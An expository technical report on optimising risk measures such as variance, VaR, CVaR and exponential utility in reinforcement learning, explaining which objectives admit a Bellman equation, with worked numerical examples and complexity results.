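# Optimising risk measures in reinforcement learning when no Bellman equation holds

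## Returns, Bellman equations and ways of measuring risk

In reinforcement learning, a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, using a numerical reward as feedback. The usual aim is to maximise the average total reward. This average obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which breaks one long decision problem into many short ones. Other summaries of the total reward, such as its variance or the average of its worst outcomes, have no equation that does this for the original problem, so researchers have sometimes optimised them without recursion. For example, according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022), the gradient methods then available for cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, treated the environment as a black box and ignored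 its structure from one step to the next.

### The decision process

The standard model of that structure is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and the reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A situation can usually be made to meet this condition by including enough information in the state. For example, if a car's next position depends on its speed, the state has to include the speed.

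An episode is one run of the process from a start state to an end. The return, written $G$, is the total reward of one episode:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T.$$

Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends. The factor is optional when episodes do end.

Because transitions are random, the same behaviour produces different returns in different episodes, so the return $G$ is a random variable. For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent from the start state to either a left state or a right state. The agent always receives 10 in the left state, while in the right state it receives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The episode then ends.

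A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and possibly the time step. A stationary policy is a Markov policy that ignores the time step. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier states, actions and rewards. Any of these policies can be randomised, meaning that it assigns a probability to each action instead of choosing a single one.

History-dependent policies form a much larger class than Markov policies. With ten states, two actions and a fixed start, a history-dependent rule for the tenth decision has to cover up to $10^9 \times 2^9$ histories, about 500 billion, while a Markov rule covers only ten states. Godbout and Durand (2025) recall in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that some Markov policy always attains the best possible mean return. For the risk measures below, however, the best policy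 may have to use the history.

### The Bellman equation for the mean

Fix a Markov policy. The value function $V_t(s)$ is the average of the reward still to come when the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. Write $G_t$ for that remaining reward, so that $G_t = R_{t+1} + G_{t+1}$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_t(s) &= \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,] \\
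&= \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The third holds because an average of conditional averages is the overall average, so we can average the future return separately for each next state, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of that state. This step also uses the Markov property, which makes the inner average depend only on the next state, not on how the agent got there.

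In the coin example, the left state has value 10 and the right state has value $0.4 \times (-50) + 0.6 \times 100 = 40$, so the start state has value $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 40 = 25$. Calculating the start state's value requires only the right state's value, 40, and not the spread of outcomes there.

To find a good policy, and not merely evaluate a given one, put a maximum over actions in front:

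$$V^*_t(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + V^*_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\,].$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It works because a higher mean return at a next state never lowers the mean return at the state before it, so the agent can optimise the last decision first and work backwards.

With ten states, two actions and ten time steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, roughly $10^{30}$. Working backwards avoids evaluating each of them and takes only 200 one-step averages, one for each combination of state, time and action.

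A second benefit appears when the agent does not know the probabilities and has to learn from samples. Suppose, in the coin example, that a second start state always leads to the right state, and that the agent has seen 100 episodes from the first start and 900 from the second. Averaging the 100 returns from the first start estimates its value with a standard error of about 5.4. The agent can instead estimate the value of the right state from all of its roughly 950 visits there, then use the Bellman equation to combine that estimate with the observed frequency of the coin. This reduces the standard error to about 1.9. The 900 episodes from the second start improve the estimate for the first because, by the Markov property, the expected return from the right state does not depend on how the agent reached it.

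Temporal-difference learning turns this into an algorithm that runs while the episode is still going on. After each step, the agent nudges its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward plus the estimate for the state it has reached:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\,[\,R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,],$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. It needs no model of the environment, and it does not have to wait for the return. Q-learning is the version that learns a value for each pair of state and action, with the maximum from the optimality equation built in. With a separate table entry for each pair, it converges to the optimal values provided that the agent keeps trying every pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, as Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, sets out.

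### Why the mean may not be enough

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) starts from a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1000. Both are worth 50 on average. Most people take the certain 50, but an agent that maximises the mean is indifferent.

Prashanth and Fu give the example of a commuter who normally wants the shortest expected journey, but who may sensibly choose a different route on the morning of an important meeting, one that is slower on average but very unlikely to have a huge delay. Godbout and Durand mention planning a surgical path to an organ, where the shortest route may be one to avoid because it passes close to an artery.

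Prashanth and Fu decline to recommend a particular risk measure because they think the choice depends on the problem and on the person solving it.

### Variance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

At the start, the coin example is a lottery that pays −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. Its mean is $-10 + 5 + 30 = 25$.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

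$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = 0.2 \times 75^2 + 0.5 \times 15^2 + 0.3 \times 75^2 = 2925.$$

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 54. Variance is the oldest measure of risk in finance, and the standard complaint against it is that it treats good and bad surprises alike. For example, raising the top prize from 100 to 200 makes no outcome worse but increases the variance from 2925 to 9525.

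Tail measures focus on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, where the risk level $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile, the smallest number $z$ such that the return is at most $z$ with probability at least $\alpha$. For the lottery at level 0.5, the VaR is 10, because the return is at most −50 with probability only 0.2 and at most 10 with probability 0.7. A chance constraint is closely related to VaR. It fixes the threshold and limits the probability of falling below it, whereas a VaR limit fixes the probability and constrains the threshold.

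Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. The exact definition averages the VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\,d\beta.$$

At level 0.5 the worst half of the lottery consists of the whole 0.2 of probability at −50 and another 0.3 taken from the outcome 10. The CVaR is therefore

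$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

Textbooks often give a shorter definition of CVaR, the average return given that the return is no higher than the VaR. For the lottery, this gives $-5/0.7$, about −7.1, because it includes all of the probability at 10 instead of only the part that belongs to the worst half. Godbout and Durand state the shorter definition only for continuous distributions, where the two definitions agree. Lotteries, simulations and finite samples are all discrete, so the difference matters in practice. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for discrete distributions.

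| Risk level $\alpha$ | VaR of the lottery | CVaR of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.2 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −14 |
| 0.7 | 10 | −7.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 |

At level 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as the level falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. The CVaR changes continuously with the level, while the VaR jumps. The VaR also does not reflect how bad the tail is. If the −50 becomes −5000, the VaR at level 0.5 is still 10, but the CVaR drops from −14 to −1994. CVaR is popular where disasters matter largely because of this sensitivity, and Godbout and Durand call it the gold standard in banking regulation.

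### Costs, rewards and the direction of alpha

Sign conventions differ between papers in this field. In this report, $G$ is a reward, higher is better for every measure except variance, and a small $\alpha$ means more caution. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also work with rewards and a small $\alpha$, but they state CVaR as a loss, so their CVaR for the lottery at level 0.5 is +14 and a cautious agent minimises it.

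Finance usually defines risk measures in terms of losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in the paper that made CVaR a practical tool for choosing portfolios, define VaR as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability, typically a large one such as 0.95. Delage's slides and *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) use the same convention, and in the latter the tail average is multiplied by $1/(1-\alpha)$ instead of $1/\alpha$. Their level 0.95 corresponds to level 0.05 here. Caution grows with $\alpha$ in their notation, so a result about small $\alpha$ can concern nearly risk-neutral agents in one paper and very cautious agents in another.

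### Static and nested objectives

The numbers above all use a static risk objective, which applies a measure once, to the distribution of the whole return as seen from the start. A nested risk objective applies the measure again at every step, to the value of what follows.

The nested and static values of CVaR differ in the two-step coin example. The left state is worth 10. The worst half of the right state's returns consists of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is −20. At the start, the worst half of a fair coin toss between 10 and −20 is −20, so the nested value is −20. The static value is −14 for the same distribution of returns. If a single draw had determined the return, the nested value would also have been −14. The mean is 25 in both cases.

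In a table of a thousand finished episodes, the worst half would average about −14. Calculating −20 would also require knowing when each part of the outcome was revealed. For a different measure, based on the exponential function, *Beyond Expectation* (2026) proves that with discounted rewards the nested value understates the static one for a risk-averse agent. It also bounds the gap by a quantity that grows with the length of the problem.

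The nested form has a Bellman equation by construction, but the resulting number is hard to interpret, as Delage and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) both point out. *Ergodic Risk Measures* also warns that much of the literature uses "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although formally a dynamic risk measure is any sequence of one-step measures and need not be nested. The static form is easy to interpret, but it can violate what Delage calls dynamic consistency, so the plan that is best at the start may no longer be the one the agent would choose halfway through.

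## Which objectives have a Bellman equation

The Bellman equation for the mean gives the average return of a fixed policy, and with a maximum over actions it also gives the best policy. Many other measures of the return have a recursion that evaluates a fixed policy but no recursion that finds the best policy.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Because $G_t = R_{t+1} + G_{t+1}$, the whole distribution of the return obeys a recursion under any fixed Markov policy. The distribution at a state is a mixture of the distributions at the possible next states, each shifted by the reward on the way there and weighted by its transition probability. An agent that stores these distributions can compute the variance, the CVaR or any other measure at every state. Storing them is difficult because, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) point out in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, the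 number of different possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps. The practical question is whether a few numbers per state can replace the full distribution.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) calls a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at a state can be computed from the immediate reward and the same statistics at the next states, using a formula that is the same for every decision process. The mean is closed on its own, and so is the pair of mean and variance, but the variance alone is not. In the coin example, the left state has mean 10 and variance 0, and the right state has mean 40 and variance 5400. The variance at the start is the average of the two variances, 2700, plus the variance of the two means, 225. The total is 2925, as calculated earlier from the full lottery. An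 agent that stored only the variances could not compute the 225.

Few sets of statistics are closed. Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, the only closed sets of averages of functions of the return are sets of moments, meaning the averages of $G$, $G^2$, $G^3$ and so on up to some power, or equivalent combinations of them. Without discounting, the averages of $G^k e^{\lambda G}$ for $k$ from 0 up to some power also form a closed set.

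*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to statistics that are not averages of a function. The minimum return is closed, since the worst return from a state is the smallest sum of a reward and the worst return from the next state. The maximum is closed for the same reason. Quantiles such as VaR are not closed, and adding a finite number of other statistics does not make them closed.

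The median, which is the VaR at level 0.5, has no Bellman equation. Suppose the next state is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and B always pays 10. If A always pays 0, the median at the start is 0. If A instead pays 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, the median at A is still 0, but the median at the start is 10. The medians at the next states are the same in both problems, so no formula can recover the median at the start from them.

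An agent that learns from experience faces a further restriction, because it sees sampled next states and not their probabilities. Cho and colleagues therefore also ask whether the agent can estimate the updated statistics from such samples without systematic error. The minimum fails this test because a sample can miss the worst next state. Only the moments, and without discounting their exponential relatives, are both closed and free of this bias. The mean and variance pass as a pair, provided that the agent samples at least two next states. (The estimator in the paper divides the squared differences among $k$ sampled means by $k$; it is unbiased only with $k-1$.)

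Sets of statistics that are not closed can still give good approximations. Rowland and colleagues tested expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, on a chain of 15 states. When the algorithm treated the stored expectiles as if they were possible returns, the learned distribution collapsed towards a single value. When it instead constructed a distribution with those expectiles at each next state and applied the recursion to that distribution, the errors stayed low.

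Marthe and colleagues show that with $N$ stored quantiles, $H$ steps and rewards that span a range $\Delta$, the error in the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most $H^2\Delta/(2N\alpha)$. In their test on a chain of up to 70 steps, the error grew with the square of the chain's length, though the bound overstated it by a constant factor. A recursion can therefore compute the CVaR of a fixed policy to any accuracy if it stores enough quantiles.

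### Choosing actions along the way

A recursion that searches for the best policy by working backwards must fix the action at each state before computing the earlier steps. Marthe and colleagues study the recursion of this kind that keeps the most information. Starting at the last step, it computes the exact return distribution of every action in every state and keeps the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen objective. It then mixes and shifts the kept distributions to get those for the previous step, and repeats. They call an objective Bellman optimisable if this procedure attains the best possible score at every state and time in every undiscounted finite-horizon problem.

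Write $\Phi$ for the objective, and $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ for distributions of the return. A Bellman-optimisable objective must have two properties.

- **Independence:** if $\Phi(\mu) \ge \Phi(\nu)$, then $\Phi(p\mu + (1-p)\xi) \ge \Phi(p\nu + (1-p)\xi)$ for every $\xi$ and every probability $p$.
- **Translation:** if $\Phi(\mu) \ge \Phi(\nu)$, then the ranking does not reverse when the same constant $c$ is added to every outcome of both.

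If independence or translation fails, the proof constructs a small problem where the recursion makes the wrong choice. For independence, the agent moves with probability $p$ to a state where it chooses between $\mu$ and $\nu$, and otherwise to a state with return distribution $\xi$. Suppose $\mu$ scores higher than $\nu$, but the mixture of $\nu$ with $\xi$ scores higher than the mixture of $\mu$ with $\xi$. The recursion compares $\mu$ with $\nu$ alone and keeps $\mu$, although choosing $\nu$ gives a higher score from the start state. For translation, the agent collects a deterministic reward $c$ and then chooses between $\mu$ and $\nu$. The recursion again compares the two without $c$, so it keeps the wrong one if adding $c$ reverses their ranking.

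Independence is the central axiom of the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Their theorem implies that any continuous objective with this property ranks distributions in the same order as some expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$, where $f$ is a fixed function, so only expected utilities remain as candidates.

Translation then determines the shape of $f$. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the certain amount that is worth as much to the agent as a fair coin toss between 0 and $h$. By the translation property, adding any $x$ to both options leaves them equally good:

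$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f(x + \varphi(h)).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $\varphi'(0) = \tfrac12$ and then

$$f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

The ratio of $f''$ to $f'$ is therefore the same at every $x$. If the ratio is zero, $f$ is a straight line and the objective is the mean. Otherwise $f$ is an exponential, up to scaling and an added constant. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the mean and the exponential utilities are the only continuous Bellman-optimisable objectives, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies the same way.

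### The exponential utility and its recursion

The usual form of the exponential utility applies a logarithm at the end, so that the result is in the same units as the return:

$$U_\lambda(G) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big].$$

A negative $\lambda$ describes a cautious agent and a positive $\lambda$ one that seeks risk. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the utility approaches the mean. For small $\lambda$, it is roughly the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) give this expansion in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*. It is exact for a Gaussian return, but Marthe and colleagues print the Gaussian formula without the factor of one half, as the mean plus $\lambda$ times the variance. With $\lambda = -0.01$, the exponential utility of the lottery from the coin example is 11.4. The expansion gives 10.4 with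 the factor of one half and −4.3 without it.

Noorani and colleagues also recall a second interpretation of the cautious version. An adversary changes the probabilities to minimise the mean return plus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities, and the cautious version equals that minimum. A cautious agent of this type therefore also guards against errors in its model.

The Bellman optimality equation, which goes back to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972, is

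$$Q_t(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda\left(R_{t+1} + \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(S_{t+1},a')\right)} \,\Big|\, S_t = s,\, A_t = a\Big].$$

It works because $e^{\lambda(r+g)} = e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda g}$. Rewards the agent has already received multiply every option by the same positive factor, so they never affect which option is best. In the coin example with $\lambda = -0.01$, the left state is worth 10 and the right state 12.8. Combining them at the start gives 11.4, the same as for a single draw. But for CVaR at level 0.5, the two-step calculation gave −20 and the single draw −14.

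Vivek Borkar's version of Q-learning, which averages the exponentials of the values instead of the values themselves, converges from samples, without a model of the environment. Learning can still be inefficient, even though the Bellman equation makes planning efficient when the probabilities are known. Cho and colleagues cite a result by Hao Liang and Zhi-Quan Luo that, in the worst case, the total shortfall of any learning algorithm for this objective must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

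### Why storing the whole distribution does not help

CVaR has no Bellman equation even if the agent knows the full return distribution at every state instead of a single number. Distributional reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn return distributions, therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

The theorem rules out a fix that stores more detail about the future, because the recursion in the definition already stores every distribution exactly. In the problem where the recursion fails, the agent knows $\mu$ and $\nu$ perfectly when it chooses between them. It lacks information about the rest of the problem, either the distribution $\xi$ on the branch that chance did not take or the reward $c$ that it has already collected.

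Some deep reinforcement learning agents still pick actions by applying a tail measure to learned return distributions at each step. Marthe and colleagues conclude that such agents are not guaranteed to find the best policy for that measure. They add that in some experiments these agents reached a higher mean return, or reached it faster, and suggest that changing the objective changes how the agent explores.

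### How much the theorem excludes

The definition covers all problems, so an objective that fails it can still have a Bellman equation in a particular problem. If nothing is random, every deterministic policy has a single possible return, and any sensible objective ranks these policies as the mean does. A more useful case is when the only reward comes at the end. The agent has then collected nothing when it makes its choices, so the translation property is not needed, and every expected utility has an ordinary Bellman equation, obtained by replacing the final reward $r$ with $f(r)$ and maximising the mean. The same holds when the state contains the running total, as in an investment problem where the state includes current wealth.

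Marthe and colleagues also require the objective to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the return distribution, measured by the average gap between quantiles, has a small effect on the objective. The worst possible return is not continuous, since a tiny probability of a much lower return can change it by a large amount. But it does have a Bellman equation, in which the agent maximises over actions the smallest sum of reward and next value. The published lemma uses strict inequalities for independence, which would wrongly exclude the worst case, because two distributions with different minima have the same minimum once both are mixed with a distribution whose minimum is lower than either. The proof supports the weaker form given above, which the worst case satisfies. CVaR therefore has a Bellman equation at level 1, where it is the mean, and in the limit at level 0, where it is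 the worst case, but at no level in between.

VaR would not have a Bellman equation even if continuity were not required. It violates independence as well as continuity, and the argument that independence is necessary does not use continuity.

The remaining restriction is that the agent's decisions depend only on the original state and the time. An agent that wants a total of at least 100 should take a guaranteed 20 if it already has 80, and gamble if it has 50, so it has to know its running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that once the state includes the running total, a recursion can optimise any expected utility in finite-horizon problems without discounting. The running total removes the need for the translation property, but the recursion still needs a form of independence, which the paper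 proves is necessary.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return satisfies $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Each step backwards multiplies the future return by $\gamma$ and adds a reward, so a preference between returns must stay the same under both operations. The mean meets this requirement, but the exponential utility does not, because multiplying the return by $\gamma$ has the same effect as replacing $\lambda$ with $\gamma\lambda$, and an agent with a different $\lambda$ may prefer a different action.

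Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel published a remedy in 1987. Seen from the start, the return from step $t$ onwards is discounted by $\gamma^t$, so the recursion uses $\lambda\gamma^t$ at step $t$. (Marthe and colleagues print the power as $\gamma^{-h}$ for step $h$, but the exponent has to be positive if steps count from the start.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts at $\lambda = -0.01$ has $\lambda \approx -0.0037$ after 100 steps, and in the long run it becomes almost indifferent to risk. The best policy therefore depends on the time, even in an environment that never changes. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed gives a simpler recursion, but it computes the nested value, which differs from the static one.

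### Time consistency in finance

Finance reached nearly the same list from a different starting point. Suppose a bank assigns a value to an uncertain future payoff. The valuation is time-consistent if replacing the payoff by the value that it will have at some later date never changes its value today. It is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the payoff. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the only dynamic risk measures with both properties are the entropic ones,

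$$\rho_t(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X} \mid \text{information at time } t\big],$$

for $\theta$ anywhere above $-\infty$ and up to and including $+\infty$. Since $\rho$ measures risk and not value, $-\rho_0$ is the exponential utility with $\lambda = -\theta$. The mean corresponds to $\theta = 0$ and the worst case to $\theta = \infty$.

The theorem applies to dynamic risk measures. By definition, these never rate a better payoff as riskier, and adding a guaranteed amount of cash lowers the risk by exactly that amount. The measure must also be "relevant", meaning that any loss with a positive probability counts as a risk, which excludes the best case, $\theta = -\infty$. The theorem includes the worst case, unlike the 2023 result, because it does not assume continuity.

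The condition on cash corresponds to the translation property. Without it, and under some continuity assumptions, Kupper and Schachermayer find that the time-consistent law-invariant valuations are those of the form $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(X)])$ for an increasing function $u$. This is the certain amount that has the same expected utility as $X$.

An agent with a general expected utility is time-consistent in that it carries out its original plan as long as it remembers what it has already earned. The Bellman equation on the original state fails only because that state omits past rewards. For VaR and CVaR, earlier papers that Kupper and Schachermayer cite give explicit examples of time inconsistency, and remembering past rewards is not enough to make the objective itself consistent.

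Dropping law invariance allows a much larger class of objectives. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) shows that every time-consistent dynamic monetary risk measure is a composition of one-step measures, which makes it a nested objective. Its value can therefore depend on when the agent learns the outcome, as it did for nested CVaR in the coin example.

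### A more general recursion

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the Bellman equation from three conditions, without assuming that rewards are added together. First, the next state must depend on the past only through some summary of it. Second, the total must be built from one-step rewards by an operation such as addition. Third, the rule that turns an uncertain total into one number must be compatible with both. This means that applying the rule in two stages must give the same result as applying it once, and that applying it to a known reward combined with an uncertain future total must give the same result as applying it to the future total alone and then combining the result with the known reward.

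Valuations of the form $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(X)])$ always satisfy the two-stage part, which corresponds to independence. When rewards are summed, only the exponential family among them, with the mean as its limit, also satisfies the part about known rewards, which corresponds to translation.

The general form shows how much the exponential owes to addition. Suppose that each step multiplies the agent's wealth by a positive random factor. For the power utility $u(x) = x^k$, with $k$ not zero, a known factor $w$ comes straight out:

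$$\big(\mathbb{E}[(wX)^k]\big)^{1/k} = w\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^k]\big)^{1/k}.$$

Power utilities have a Bellman equation on the original state when the return is a product of rewards, but exponential utilities generally do not. Rosas and colleagues prove that their conditions are sufficient for a recursion, but not that they are necessary. When a condition fails, they recommend enlarging the state, or changing the return or the probabilities until it holds.

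### Which property each objective breaks

Adding a constant to every outcome leaves the variance unchanged and moves VaR and CVaR by that constant, so all three satisfy the translation property, but none satisfies independence. The variance of a mixture depends on the distance between the means of its parts, so the best choice on one branch depends on the mean of the other. VaR and CVaR at a given level depend on a fixed fraction of all outcomes, and mixing in a third distribution changes which outcomes fall within that fraction.

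Prospect-theoretic value measures gains and losses from a fixed reference point, which violates the translation property, and distorts probabilities, which violates the independence property. Without the distortion, it would be an ordinary expected utility and would violate only translation.

| Objective | Independence | Translation | Bellman optimality equation on the original state, no discounting |
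|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | holds | holds | yes |
| Exponential utility | holds | holds | yes |
| Worst case | holds | holds | yes, though not continuous |
| Other expected utilities, such as the probability of reaching a target | holds | breaks | no |
| Variance | breaks | holds | no |
| VaR | breaks | holds | no |
| CVaR at levels between 0 and 1 | breaks | holds | no |
| Prospect-theoretic value | breaks | breaks | no |

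## Variance of the return

The variance violates only the independence property. An agent can compute the variance recursively for any fixed policy by storing one more number per state than it stores for the mean. The recursion causes problems when the agent uses it to choose actions.

### Computing the variance of a fixed policy

The variance is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return, so it is enough to find the second moment, $M_t(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t^2 \mid S_t = s]$. Squaring $G_t = R_{t+1} + G_{t+1}$ and averaging gives

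$$M_t(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1}^2 + 2R_{t+1}V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) + M_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\big].$$

The middle term was originally $2R_{t+1}G_{t+1}$. The Markov property allows $V_{t+1}$ to replace $G_{t+1}$, because the rewards after the next state do not depend on the reward received on reaching it. In the coin example, the second moment is 100 in the left state and 7000 in the right state, so it is 3550 at the start. Subtracting $25^2$ gives the variance, 2925.

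Written in terms of the variance $\sigma^2_t(s)$, the same recursion is the law of total variance:

$$\sigma^2_t(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big[R_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that the next step resolves, and the second is the average uncertainty left after it.

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived this recursion for discounted rewards, where $\gamma$ multiplies the next mean and $\gamma^2$ the next variance. He also gave recursions for all the higher moments. For a known model, the agent solves one set of linear equations for the means and another for the variances. In one of his examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can take a guaranteed 3 or wait for a state worth 20, which arrives with probability 0.2 at each step. Waiting has a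 mean of 3.33 and a variance of 13.9, so it raises the mean by 0.33 and the standard deviation from 0 to 3.7.

### Choosing actions with the recursion

Suppose a fair coin sends the agent either to a state with a certain reward of 10 or to a state where it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with mean 10 and variance 1. An agent that minimises variance by working backwards chooses the certain 0, which has no variance. The return is then 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its variance is 25. If the agent takes the gamble instead, both branches have mean 10, so the variance of the return is just the average of the variances within the branches, 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

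The gamble would still be the safer choice if its variance were 49, which would give a total variance of 24.5. But if the other branch paid 0 instead of 10, the certain 0 would be safer.

Including the mean in the objective does not help. Suppose the agent maximises the mean minus 0.25 times the variance, and the choice in the second state is between a certain 10 and a certain 20. From that state, 20 is better. From the start, taking 20 produces a return of 10 or 20 with equal probability, which scores $15 - 0.25 \times 25 = 8.75$, while taking 10 produces a certain 10, which scores 10. The agent therefore scores higher by taking the smaller reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013), in *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, point out that a limit on the variance can likewise make an agent refuse a profit that is certain to be positive but varies in size.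 They call this behaviour "irrational" because no expected utility maximiser would show it. They still consider the objective meaningful in engineering, for instance when a factory deposits material on a surface and wants uniform components.

Working backwards requires monotonicity: a plan that is at least as good as another from every next state must still be at least as good when the same first step precedes both. Sobel built a counterexample for the variance, again with a discount factor of 0.5. One state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a return of 2. The other gives no reward, and from there the agent can either leave for the good state, for a certain return of 1, or stay forever, for a certain return of 0. Both plans have zero variance from every state. If both are preceded by the same random step, which moves to the good state with probability $a$ and otherwise stays, the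 variance becomes $a(1-a)/4$ for the plan to leave and $a(1-a)$ for the plan to stay. Sobel concluded that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to actions that look better, might never stop on such an objective, or might stop at a policy that is not optimal.

The recursion does work for one variance problem, finding the policy with the least variance among those with the best possible mean. All these policies have the same mean from every state they reach, so the first term of the total variance depends only on the current action and behaves like a one-step cost. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, show that an algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time, even when episodes have no fixed length.

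### What the agent has to remember

In a second example, the first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between adding 0 or 10 to the return. A policy on the original state cannot make this choice depend on the first reward.

| Second choice | Possible returns | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 0 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 25 |
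| Always add 10 | 10 or 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Add 10 after a 0, add 0 after a 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A Markov policy that adds 10 with probability $q$ does no better, because its variance is $25 + 100q(1-q)$. Only a policy that remembers the first reward achieves zero variance, and ordinary planning finds it once the state includes the running total. This policy gives up a reward of 10 in half of all episodes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in the preprint *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use the same problem with rewards of 0 and 1 to prove that Markov policies are inferior. They note that an agent that was lucky early on may seek losses later.

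An agent that can randomise needs to remember only the running total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that randomised policies based on the time, the state and the running total can achieve every combination of mean and variance that any history-dependent policy can.

Randomising helps when the variance has a fixed limit. For example, if the choice is between a certain 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, and the limit is 0.5, a deterministic policy must choose the 0. Taking the gamble with probability 0.25 raises the mean to 0.25 with a variance of about 0.44, which is within the limit. When the objective is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, randomising is unnecessary, because the variance of a mixture is never below the average variance of its parts. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a deterministic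 policy that uses the running total of rewards is optimal for that objective.

### Planning is hard even with a known model

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study problems with a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and finitely many states, actions and rewards. The agent knows every probability. Given two numbers $m$ and $v$, they ask whether some policy has a mean return of at least $m$ and a variance of at most $v$. They prove that this question is NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomise or use the history. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found an algorithm that does this.

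The proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether $n$ given positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. With probability one half, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states, and in the $i$-th state it either adds or subtracts the $i$-th integer. The variance is zero only if the return is also 0 in this second case, so a zero-variance policy exists exactly when an equal split exists. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent can add 1 and 4 and subtract 2 and 3.

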